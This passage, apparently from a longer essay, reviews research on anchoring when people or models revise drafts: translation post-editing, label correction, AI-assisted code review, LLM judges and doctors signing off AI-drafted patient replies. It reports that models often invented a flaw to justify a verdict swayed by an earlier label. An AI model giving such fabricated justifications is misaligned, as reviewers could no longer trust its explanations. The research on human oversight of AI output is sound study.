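Readers may still prefer unaided translations without being able to identify them. Lynne Bowker and Jairo Buitrago Ciro asked Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada to choose among four translations of some library information. The unaided translation got 42% of the choices, the fully edited machine translation 24%, the lightly edited one 25% and the raw one 9%. Toral adds the shares of the two edited versions together and concludes that readers had no clear preference. Daems and colleagues compare the unaided version with the fully edited one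 and see a strong preference, which is the better reading because readers were choosing among four versions.

### Whether a better draft gives a better translation

Most clients care less about losing a little variety than about whether the draft's errors survive. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues studied this in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) with 32 professionals translating from English into Czech. Thirteen machine translation systems supplied drafts of eight documents, including news articles, a lease and an audit report. The researchers also included an existing human translation and a version with no draft.

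In the first round, 15 post-editors brought these texts up to the usual professional standard. In the second, 17 reviewers corrected the edited texts, with instructions to fix true errors and leave matters of taste alone. They graded each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical), and the researchers added up the grades for each sentence.

Better drafts needed fewer changes. But Zouhar and colleagues found no significant relation between the quality of a draft and the severity of the errors left after the first round. Most of the systems were close in quality, which would make such a relation hard to detect.

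Drafts from one strong system averaged an error score of 0.83 per sentence when they went to reviewers unedited, and 0.28 when a post-editor revised them first. Texts that post-editors translated from scratch averaged 0.61. Revising this system's drafts therefore gave better results than starting fresh, but it also took longer, at 8.0 seconds per word compared with 6.0, so extra care may explain part of the improvement.

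The second round's effect is less clear. The researchers measured how similar each text was before and after a round, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.75 for machine drafts in the first round and 0.93 in the second, which they take to confirm that the first round resolved most errors. But reviewers who received the strong system's drafts unedited changed them about as little (0.92), although they found far more errors. Post-editors had changed the same system's drafts much more (0.80). The reviewers may have made fewer changes because their instructions were narrower. They may also have expected finished work and looked less hard for problems. Nobody graded the texts after the second round, so the number of remaining errors is unknown.

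Liu and colleagues, at Google, compared drafts that were further apart in quality. Expert raters marked the errors in each passage, and a formula turned these into a score, where lower is better. The table gives the English-to-German results.

| First version | Before editing | After editing by a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-ranked translation system | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 2.98 |
| New human translation | 3.79 | 3.53 |

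Editing reduced the quality gap between the two machine drafts from 3.15 to 0.85, so 27% of it remained in the finished texts. For a similar pair of Chinese-to-English drafts, 20% remained.

Whether editing beats translating from scratch depends on the draft. Professionals who edited GPT-4's drafts scored 2.98, significantly better than the 3.79 for those who translated from scratch (lower is better). Those who edited the weaker system's drafts scored 3.83, about the same as those who started from scratch. The comparison also depends on who translates from scratch, because another professional translation of the same passages scored 2.80.

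Liu and colleagues also sent the new human translation to a second editor. The German score worsened slightly, from 3.53 to 3.70, whereas people in the study by Tao and colleagues improved on a second look. The Chinese-to-English score improved slightly, from 1.91 to 1.82.

### Translators and subject experts

A poor draft does more harm when the editor can't recognise its errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups of editors of French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. The groups were four translators, counting linguists and translation students as translators, and 16 researchers in the field. Three commercial systems, DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, produced the drafts.

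For the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, annotators marked every error and calculated a score out of 100. The drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the experts' versions 87.2. The translators' final texts were weakest when the drafts came from eTranslation, the weakest system, but its poor drafts did not seem to affect the experts' results.

By the annotators' counts, the translators correctly fixed 194 of 358 draft errors (54%), and the experts fixed 255 of 353 (72%). Most of the difference came from errors that the translators left untouched. Many of the draft errors were wrong technical terms, and someone from outside the field may have no reason to doubt a term that sounds technical. The experts introduced slightly more new errors, 33 compared with 26.

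The study is small, and the groups differed in more than expertise. The researchers had encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, so many of them knew what the text was supposed to say. All the critical errors in the edited texts came from a single abstract edited by one translator. A critical error counts 25 times as much as a minor one, so that abstract may have lowered the translators' average noticeably.

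### Heavy editing that misses the flaw

The experts made about twice as many changes as the translators and caught more errors. But a study of literal translation shows that extensive editing isn't a reliable sign of thorough correction. Translated word for word into French, "I have other fish to fry" becomes "J'ai d'autres poissons à frire", which a French reader would take to be about cooking. An editor should notice and rewrite sentences like this.

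Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, examined which passages people and models change. They took human translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages and regional varieties, along with human editors' revisions of them. They then had six open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families edit the same human drafts. They estimated how literal each draft was by combining six automatic measures, such as the share of words that match one to one with words in the source.

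People changed 52% of the passages, and the more literal a draft was, the more likely they were to change it. The models changed between 87% and 99%, but were more likely to change freer, more idiomatic human phrasing than literal drafts.

Both tendencies were weak. The correlation between literalness and the chance of a change was 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models. Because the models rewrote nearly everything, their result also depends on the few passages they left unchanged. When they changed a passage, all but one model made it less literal more often than more literal. So the models didn't generally preserve literal phrasing, though they were slightly less likely to change the more literal passages, which human editors were slightly more likely to change.

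The extensive rewriting seems to have done little good. On an automatic score that estimates errors from 0 (best) to 25, the human drafts averaged 3.0. Only the largest Gemma model did better, scoring 2.8 or 2.9 depending on whether it reasoned first. The other models made the drafts worse, very slightly for the small Gemma model and by more than two points for OLMo. The score is somewhat unfair to the models because it compares each text with the human editor's version, which often kept the draft unchanged. Even so, many changes are poor evidence that a particular flaw is gone, since a reviser could rename every variable in the nurses' program and still store clock times.

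Editors also misdirect their effort. The German editors in the study by Liu and colleagues changed 68% of GPT-4's passages but only 35% of the new human translation, although GPT-4's passages had the better quality score. Liu and colleagues suggest that human editors overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar. The difference was smaller in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), a blind study in which professionals changed 37 of 150 passages machine-translated from German to English and somewhat fewer human-translated ones. Most of the changes to both were small.

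Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the opposite weakness. When Liu and colleagues used it as the editor, it improved the new human translation from 3.79 to 2.76 but made GPT-4's slightly worse, at 3.36. In German, at least, people and models were each better at correcting the other's work. Both models are now old, but the result supports choosing a reviser whose habits differ from the writer's.

### Labels that people correct

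People also edit machine output to make many of the answer keys that researchers use to test AI systems. A *label* is the answer that someone assigns to an item, such as "noun" for a word or "vaccine hesitancy" for a remark. Labelling thousands of items by hand is slow, so researchers often have a program do it first and then ask people to correct the result. If seeing the program's labels biases people towards keeping them, the finished key will match the program's labels too often, and the program will score better than it should.

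Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect with parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammar by identifying each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. In one sentence containing "you need help", the parser labelled "help" as a verb, and the human reviewer changed it to a noun and the object of "need".

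The researchers used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and two parsers, Turbo and RBG. Five trained students rotated roles. For each sentence, one student labelled every word from scratch and a second reviewed those labels. A third corrected Turbo's labels and a fourth corrected RBG's. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. This gave three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser matched each key on both the dependency and the relation.

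| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's labels | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's labels | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human-made key. On each key made by correcting one parser's labels, that parser scored clearly higher, so a researcher who used only one corrected key would have wrongly concluded that one parser was better. Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the key corrected from its rival's labels than on the human-made key. The parsers made some of the same choices, so reviewers who accepted those choices from one parser also raised the other's score.

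### How the inflation arises

Two numbers determine the size of the inflation. Let *m* be the share of items on which the program agrees with people who label from scratch. Let *c* be the chance that a reviewer keeps the program's label on an item where someone working from scratch would have chosen a different one. If reviewers also keep every label that they would have chosen themselves, the program's score on the corrected key is

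*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*.

For Turbo, *m* is 0.823 and the score on its own key is 0.892, so *c* is about 0.39, meaning that the reviewers accepted about two in five of the labels that people working from scratch would have rejected.

The formula also shows that weak programs gain most, because reviewers see more doubtful labels from them. If *c* were 0.39 for every program, one that actually agreed with people on 50% of items would appear to agree on 70%, and one that agreed on 90% would appear to agree on 94%, so the gap between them would appear to be 24 points instead of 40.

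The parser may have been right where people working from scratch made mistakes, so its higher score on the corrected key doesn't prove that the key is wrong. The fifth student therefore judged the disagreements between the keys without knowing which was which. The student preferred the label made from scratch to the one corrected from Turbo in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to the one corrected from RBG in 57% to 61%.

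The judges' preference for the human-made key was much stronger, at 74% to 85%, when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, the judges were almost evenly split. Two people had worked on each label in the human-made key but only one on each corrected label, so some of the preference may reflect the extra work rather than the absence of a draft.

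An influential earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. The 1993 paper on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of labelled English sentences, reported that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better and more consistent results. Agreement between annotators was 92.8% when they labelled from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the program's labels. Anchoring can produce some of that increase, because two people who start from the same draft will agree wherever both leave it alone. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of quality when the annotators have all seen the same draft.

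As a compromise, Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch, since disagreement between parsers suggests an error. They did not test this scheme. It would work less well with programs that make the same mistakes, as capable language models often do.

### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) found a larger effect on a task with less clear answers. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label remarks from community conversations. The main set had 200 remarks about COVID-19 vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "family and friends" or "not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each remark, and a label went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4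 or Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the answer key from unaided workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference in scores came from the key. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers.

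Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, majorities of workers chose 40% of the labels it would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, majorities chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase.

Majority voting makes this kind of shift larger. Suppose that 40% of people would choose a certain label unaided, and that seeing it as a suggestion raises this to 70%. The chance that at least three of five people choose it then rises from 32% to 84%. A vote cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but here the same suggestion has pushed all five people towards the same label. More voters would make the problem worse, since a larger group is even more likely to choose the label most people favour.

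The suggestions may have helped somewhat, since 20 labels are hard to keep in mind and a suggestion could remind someone of one that fits. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert key or independent judges, so they can't say how much of the change was improvement. Workers with suggestions were more confident but no faster. Unaided workers spent 54 seconds on each remark, while those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

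The shift could change the conclusions someone draws from the conversations as well as how a model scores. Unaided workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 remarks, making it the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. Workers who had GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common. Someone with only the second set of labels would see no sign of a problem, since at least three people had approved each label. Schroeder and colleagues could see the difference because they had also paid people to label the same remarks from scratch.

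## Code reviews that start from an AI's findings

People who correct labels assigned by a program look at every item, but a code reviewer has to decide where to look. An AI's list of findings can therefore also affect which parts of the code the reviewer examines.

In *code review*, a programmer reads a change someone else wrote before it becomes part of the project, comments on any problems, and either approves it or asks for more work. The change usually arrives as a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits with a title and a description. An AI can also comment on the pull request, often before a person has read it.

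A person who reviews code after an AI can anchor on both the code and the AI's review. Someone anchored on the code of the nurses' program may confirm that it subtracts clock times correctly without asking whether it should store clock times at all. If the AI has already commented on the midnight rule and the variable names, the person may also anchor on those comments, and stop after checking them and agreeing. Anchoring on the AI's review is easier to prevent, because a team can hide the AI's comments from the reviewer but not the code.

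### A controlled experiment

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an earlier review affected 29 developers, who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues across the Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The issues included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, but nothing as obvious as a crash. For example, a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8.

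The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 under each of three treatments:

- **No AI review:** The developer reviewed the program unaided.
- **ChatGPT review:** The developer started from a review by GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others.
- **Complete review:** The researchers wrote a review that covered exactly the planted issues, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developer that it was automatic.

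The table gives averages unless it says otherwise.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
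| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average. (Dividing 7.1 by 8.8 gives 81%, so they probably deleted more from the longer reviews.) Programmers on real projects act on AI comments much less often. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 89%, because developers in the experiment kept a comment by doing nothing, whereas on a real project somebody has to change the code.

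ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Suppose a developer kept all of those and found half of the rest, as unaided developers did with the full set. The final review would then contain about

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

of the planted issues. The actual median was 50%, so the developers added little to what ChatGPT had found. Part of the shortfall may be because the issues ChatGPT missed were also harder for people. The experiment is also too small to measure the effect precisely. From the published estimates, the odds of finding a planted issue with ChatGPT's review could be anywhere from half to double the odds without it.

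The developers' comments clustered around the places ChatGPT had named. In one program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues on lines that only one of them had commented on, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments found only three. Some clustering is inevitable, because people who keep the same comments are commenting on the same lines. Stronger evidence is that developers with ChatGPT's review added only 4.7 issues of their own, while unaided developers found 7.7, although ChatGPT's review would already have included some of those 7.7. Tufano and colleagues didn't track the developers' eyes, so they can't tell whether people skipped the other lines or read them and found nothing.

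The extra issues in the ChatGPT group were mostly minor. Two outside developers, who agreed with each other only modestly, rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed the hexadecimal bug, and one of the points that both raters considered minor was a suggestion to add comments to a method whose logic ChatGPT had called sound.

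The AI's review saved no time in the experiment, but the differences in time were not statistically significant, so they don't show that it slowed people down.

An earlier review can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some of whom could see existing comments. The comments helped those reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

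### What the complete review adds

Developers who received the complete review kept almost everything in it, so they usually reported every planted issue. Only 12 of the 48 reviews in the other two treatments included them all. The developers were evidently willing to accept serious findings, and those who received ChatGPT's review reported fewer because many were missing from that review.

Even with a perfect list of findings, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they worked unaided. They had to understand each comment and check it against the code, which can take as long as finding the problem.

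The developers also added an average of 5.6 issues of their own, so they didn't just approve the list. But the complete review included every planted issue and no false findings, so it can't show whether developers would reject a convincing false alarm or notice that a trusted tool had missed something serious.

### What newer agents catch

Models released since GPT-4 find far more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had confirmed and fixed each bug, and the agents reviewed the pull requests that had introduced them. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. On code from two large company projects, performance fell by up to 25.5%,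 partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone.

Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged into the project, and the other half came to light afterwards. This is how the researchers chose the bugs, so the 50% isn't a measure of human skill. The agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had let through. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%, which is

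0.50 + 0.50 × 0.642.

This assumes that people would still find everything they found before there was an agent, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt. If reviewers accepted the agent's correct findings and added nothing, the total would be 71.9%. Anchoring could therefore lower the total here by at most about ten percentage points, because a better agent leaves less for people to find.

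Agents can anchor on the code as well. In one Selenium task, every model approved a condition whose behavior differed from the purpose given in both a code comment and the pull request's description. In an Elasticsearch task, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the same file against it. These examples come from a close reading of only 20 tasks, but they resemble the earlier cases in which models kept plausible flaws in code they were adapting. Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in 56.2%. They ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

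Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare two ways of adding a further review. When a second agent improved the first one's review, the share of bugs in the top five comments rose by 1.4 percentage points for bugs caught before merging and 3.0 points for those found later. Pooling three independent reviews did slightly better, raising the share by 2.4 and 4.6 points, but cost considerably more. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive review raised it by 5.6 and 5.0 points at about the original cost.

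A much smaller test had a similar result. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) reports that two review passes caught 18 of 24 planted defects when the second pass included another model's list of findings, and 22 when it didn't. The test used only eight programs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

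Reviewers may also read code differently if they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People wrote all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with a supposed date and prompt. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

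Participants looked longer at labelled passages. They spent about 5 seconds more on a 6-line passage that otherwise took 15, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. The difference was negligible on very short passages. But the label didn't change how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

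Many participants believed they had been more thorough, while 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. Some of the extra time may have come from the prompt in the label, which 14 participants used in their review, several by looking back and forth between it and the code. Jump length is also an indirect measure of thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

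*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, asking them to rank eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. Running the code or otherwise trying it out rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests to 4.91 for AI-written ones. The eye-tracking study couldn't have detected such a change because it provided no tests and focused on reading. But its participants misjudged how thorough they had been, which is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution.

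### At once or on request

Developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected AI to review code before a person does. Tufano and colleagues instead recommend using the AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using an AI assistant for code review at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. For one, an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini immediately provided a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it only answered the developer's questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to the finding that highlighted lines can draw attention away from other problems.

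Most of the developers preferred to get the AI's review upfront, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to ask the assistant instead when they knew the code well. One worried about being "colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else. This developer suggested that the AI first summarise what the code does, then the person look for problems, and only then the AI list any others.

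That proposal separates the overview from the specific findings, which the experiment presented together. Developers liked the immediate review largely for its overview, which could orient a reader without directing them to particular faults. The researchers collected opinions and observations but did not count the problems people found, so the preference for immediate reviews is little evidence of which arrangement catches more. Reviewers may also dislike the effects of an arrangement they find convenient. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of respondents said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

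Hiding an AI's proposed changes from reviewers can prevent delays. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes for the author. When reviewers could see these changes, reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the tool hid the changes from reviewers unless they clicked to see them.

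### Models given an earlier verdict

A model reviewing code often receives the results of earlier checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how these results affect whether a model judges code to have a security vulnerability. They gave eight models the same code with a sentence saying that an automated analysis had marked it either SAFE or VULNERABLE. The C and C++ part of the test had 435 vulnerable code samples and 435 harmless counterparts.

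The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, five of the models called code vulnerable when the earlier verdict was VULNERABLE rather than SAFE.

| Model | Vulnerable code | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

Correct detections and false alarms rose or fell together. The earlier verdict made most models more likely to call code vulnerable, but hardly better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT 5.2 became less likely to call code vulnerable, mainly when it read that another tool had found a vulnerability. It barely reacted to softer wording, which said that the code had passed or not passed its checks. Mistral Small 3 reversed direction, with a change on vulnerable code of −9.4 points under the explicit verdict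 and +21.6 under the softer one.

Following an earlier verdict isn't necessarily irrational for a model, since a real security scanner is right more often than chance. Shahriar and colleagues had attached each verdict to all the code regardless of its contents, but the models couldn't know that. They reply that a useful warning should prompt closer inspection, which would not turn up vulnerabilities in harmless code. They also found that models often invented a flaw to justify a changed verdict. In another part of the study, telling GPT 5.2 that a security expert had written the code corrected nine of its wrong verdicts, but the model identified the real flaw in only two of them. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have discouraged careful analysis.

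### Judges given an earlier score

Developers also use models to score drafts and decide whether they need another revision. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the score from an earlier round affects the next one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. The texts were summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers, and each judge saw them under three conditions:

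- *S*₀: the text alone
- *S*₁: the text and a note that it was a revision
- *S*₂: the text, the same note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The total effect on the average score splits into two parts:

*S*₂ − *S*₀ = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*S*₂ − *S*₁).

*S*₁ − *S*₀ is the effect of calling the text a revision, and *S*₂ − *S*₁ is the effect of everything added after that. For one story, which the researchers selected because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1's average scores were 5.00 (*S*₀), 4.80 (*S*₁) and 4.36 (*S*₂). Calling the story a revision lowered the score by 0.20, and the additions lowered it by a further 0.44. We can't attribute the 0.44 to the earlier score alone, because the additions also include the attempt number. Isolating the earlier score's effect would require another condition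 with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of that score.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the last condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the falls were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Two of the seven models lowered their scores by less than a tenth of a point. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average compared with about 0.3 for the other types of text, so this study is only slight evidence of a problem in code review. All the earlier scores were below the acceptance mark, so the study can't show whether a high score would have made the judges too lenient.

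Human reviewers can show a similar bias. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) found that novice reviewers of research papers judged a paper less favourably if they knew another venue had rejected it. The study suggests anchoring and deference to more experienced reviewers as possible explanations.

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the effect on error correction more directly with 441 messages from a company's compliance system, using human labels as the right answers. An older model had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 got 21.6% of those 222 right when it labelled them again without seeing the old labels. Telling it the task was a revision made almost no difference (23.0%), but also showing it the wrong label and the attempt number reduced the figure to 11.3%. In the earlier notation, *r*, the chance of repairing a wrong draft, was about half *p0*, the chance that a fresh start succeeds.

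On the other 219 messages, which the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Telling the model to disregard the earlier information prevented this loss, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. A similar instruction did not reduce the effect in a test with numerical scores, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it.

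## Human sign-off on AI-written drafts as a form of oversight

Many organisations let an AI write a document as long as a named person approves it before anyone uses it. This *sign-off* makes that person responsible for the text, even if they barely read it. It is also meant to catch errors, but how many it removes depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which the signature doesn't show. The care home's manager could study every line of the nurses' program, approve it in good faith, and still miss that it underpays the night shift when the clocks go back.

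### Doctors approving replies to patients

Patients in the United States can often write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use AI to help answer these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it, discards it or sends it unchanged.

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-written drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

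- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 doctors missed each error and only one addressed all four errors. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 15 of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use.

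At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft and left the error in.

The study had no group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts, so it can't show whether the drafts made the replies worse. The effect probably differs from error to error. A doctor writing unaided would be unlikely to misspell that medication. But one who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice anyway, and a tired one might have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug.

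Some other studies did include unaided replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, mostly written by older models. In one, on questions about the retina, replies that experts wrote with GPT-4's help scored best for quality and took less time than unaided ones. In another, cancer doctors' replies became more consistent when they had GPT-4's drafts. Anchoring could explain this, but so could drafts that reminded every doctor of the same good advice. About 7% of the unedited drafts in that study posed a risk of severe harm or death.

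Clinicians in live trials seem to have been warier than the doctors in the simulation. Overall use of the drafts was between 12% and 20% in three of the trials, though in one it later rose to 35.8%. In that trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. But a clinician who discards a draft may already have read it and been influenced by how it frames the problem.

The time savings were also modest. In one trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and wrote longer replies. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a study at New York University.

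### How much a doctor would change

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing that AI drafts need. No clinician edited a draft for the study. The researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written separately, and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add to turn one into the other. They combined two shares:

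- *P*, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep
- *R*, the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contained

The combined score for a draft is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which the researchers interpret as the expected reduction in editing. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *P* was 0.20 and *R* was 0.43, so a clinician would delete four fifths of a typical draft and still write more than half of the reply.

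Much of what the clinician would delete was medical content that clinicians seldom include. Smaller models without special instructions gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a medical plan, such as a blood test, in 82%, compared with 19%. But they asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. A physician asked if she might be pregnant, whereas the AI suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, a reply in which a reviewer would find nothing obviously false.

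These estimates describe a clinician whom the draft has not influenced. A real editor will often accept a sentence they would never have written. If researchers collected both estimated and actual edits for the same messages, the gap between them could therefore measure anchoring. Some of the gap would be harmless, because two good replies can differ. One clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another clinician, scored only 0.24, slightly below the best models.

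### Dictated notes and who corrected them

The best-known evidence for human review comes from clinical notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written clinical records, states that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures, from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

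Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
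|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians reduced the remainder by 49%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because the errors that reached them were the ones a professional had already missed. But some physicians clearly did not read closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a visible mark so the physician can fill it in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant.

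The transcriptionists could also check the text against the recording, which is the kind of outside information recommended under the third position. A physician signing a note days later has to rely mostly on memory.

Speech recognition errors are often easy to see. In one note, the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". A language model's mistakes read more smoothly. O´Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to realise that something is missing. They cite estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contain invented information, and that the notes leave out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of the errors in notes written by a language model than the catch rates from 2016 dictation suggest.

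### Errors left after review

Suppose a draft contains *e* errors on average and the reviewer catches a share *c* of them. The signed document then contains

*e*(1 − *c*)

errors, plus any that the reviewer adds. If someone working without a draft makes *u* errors, sign-off gives the better document only when

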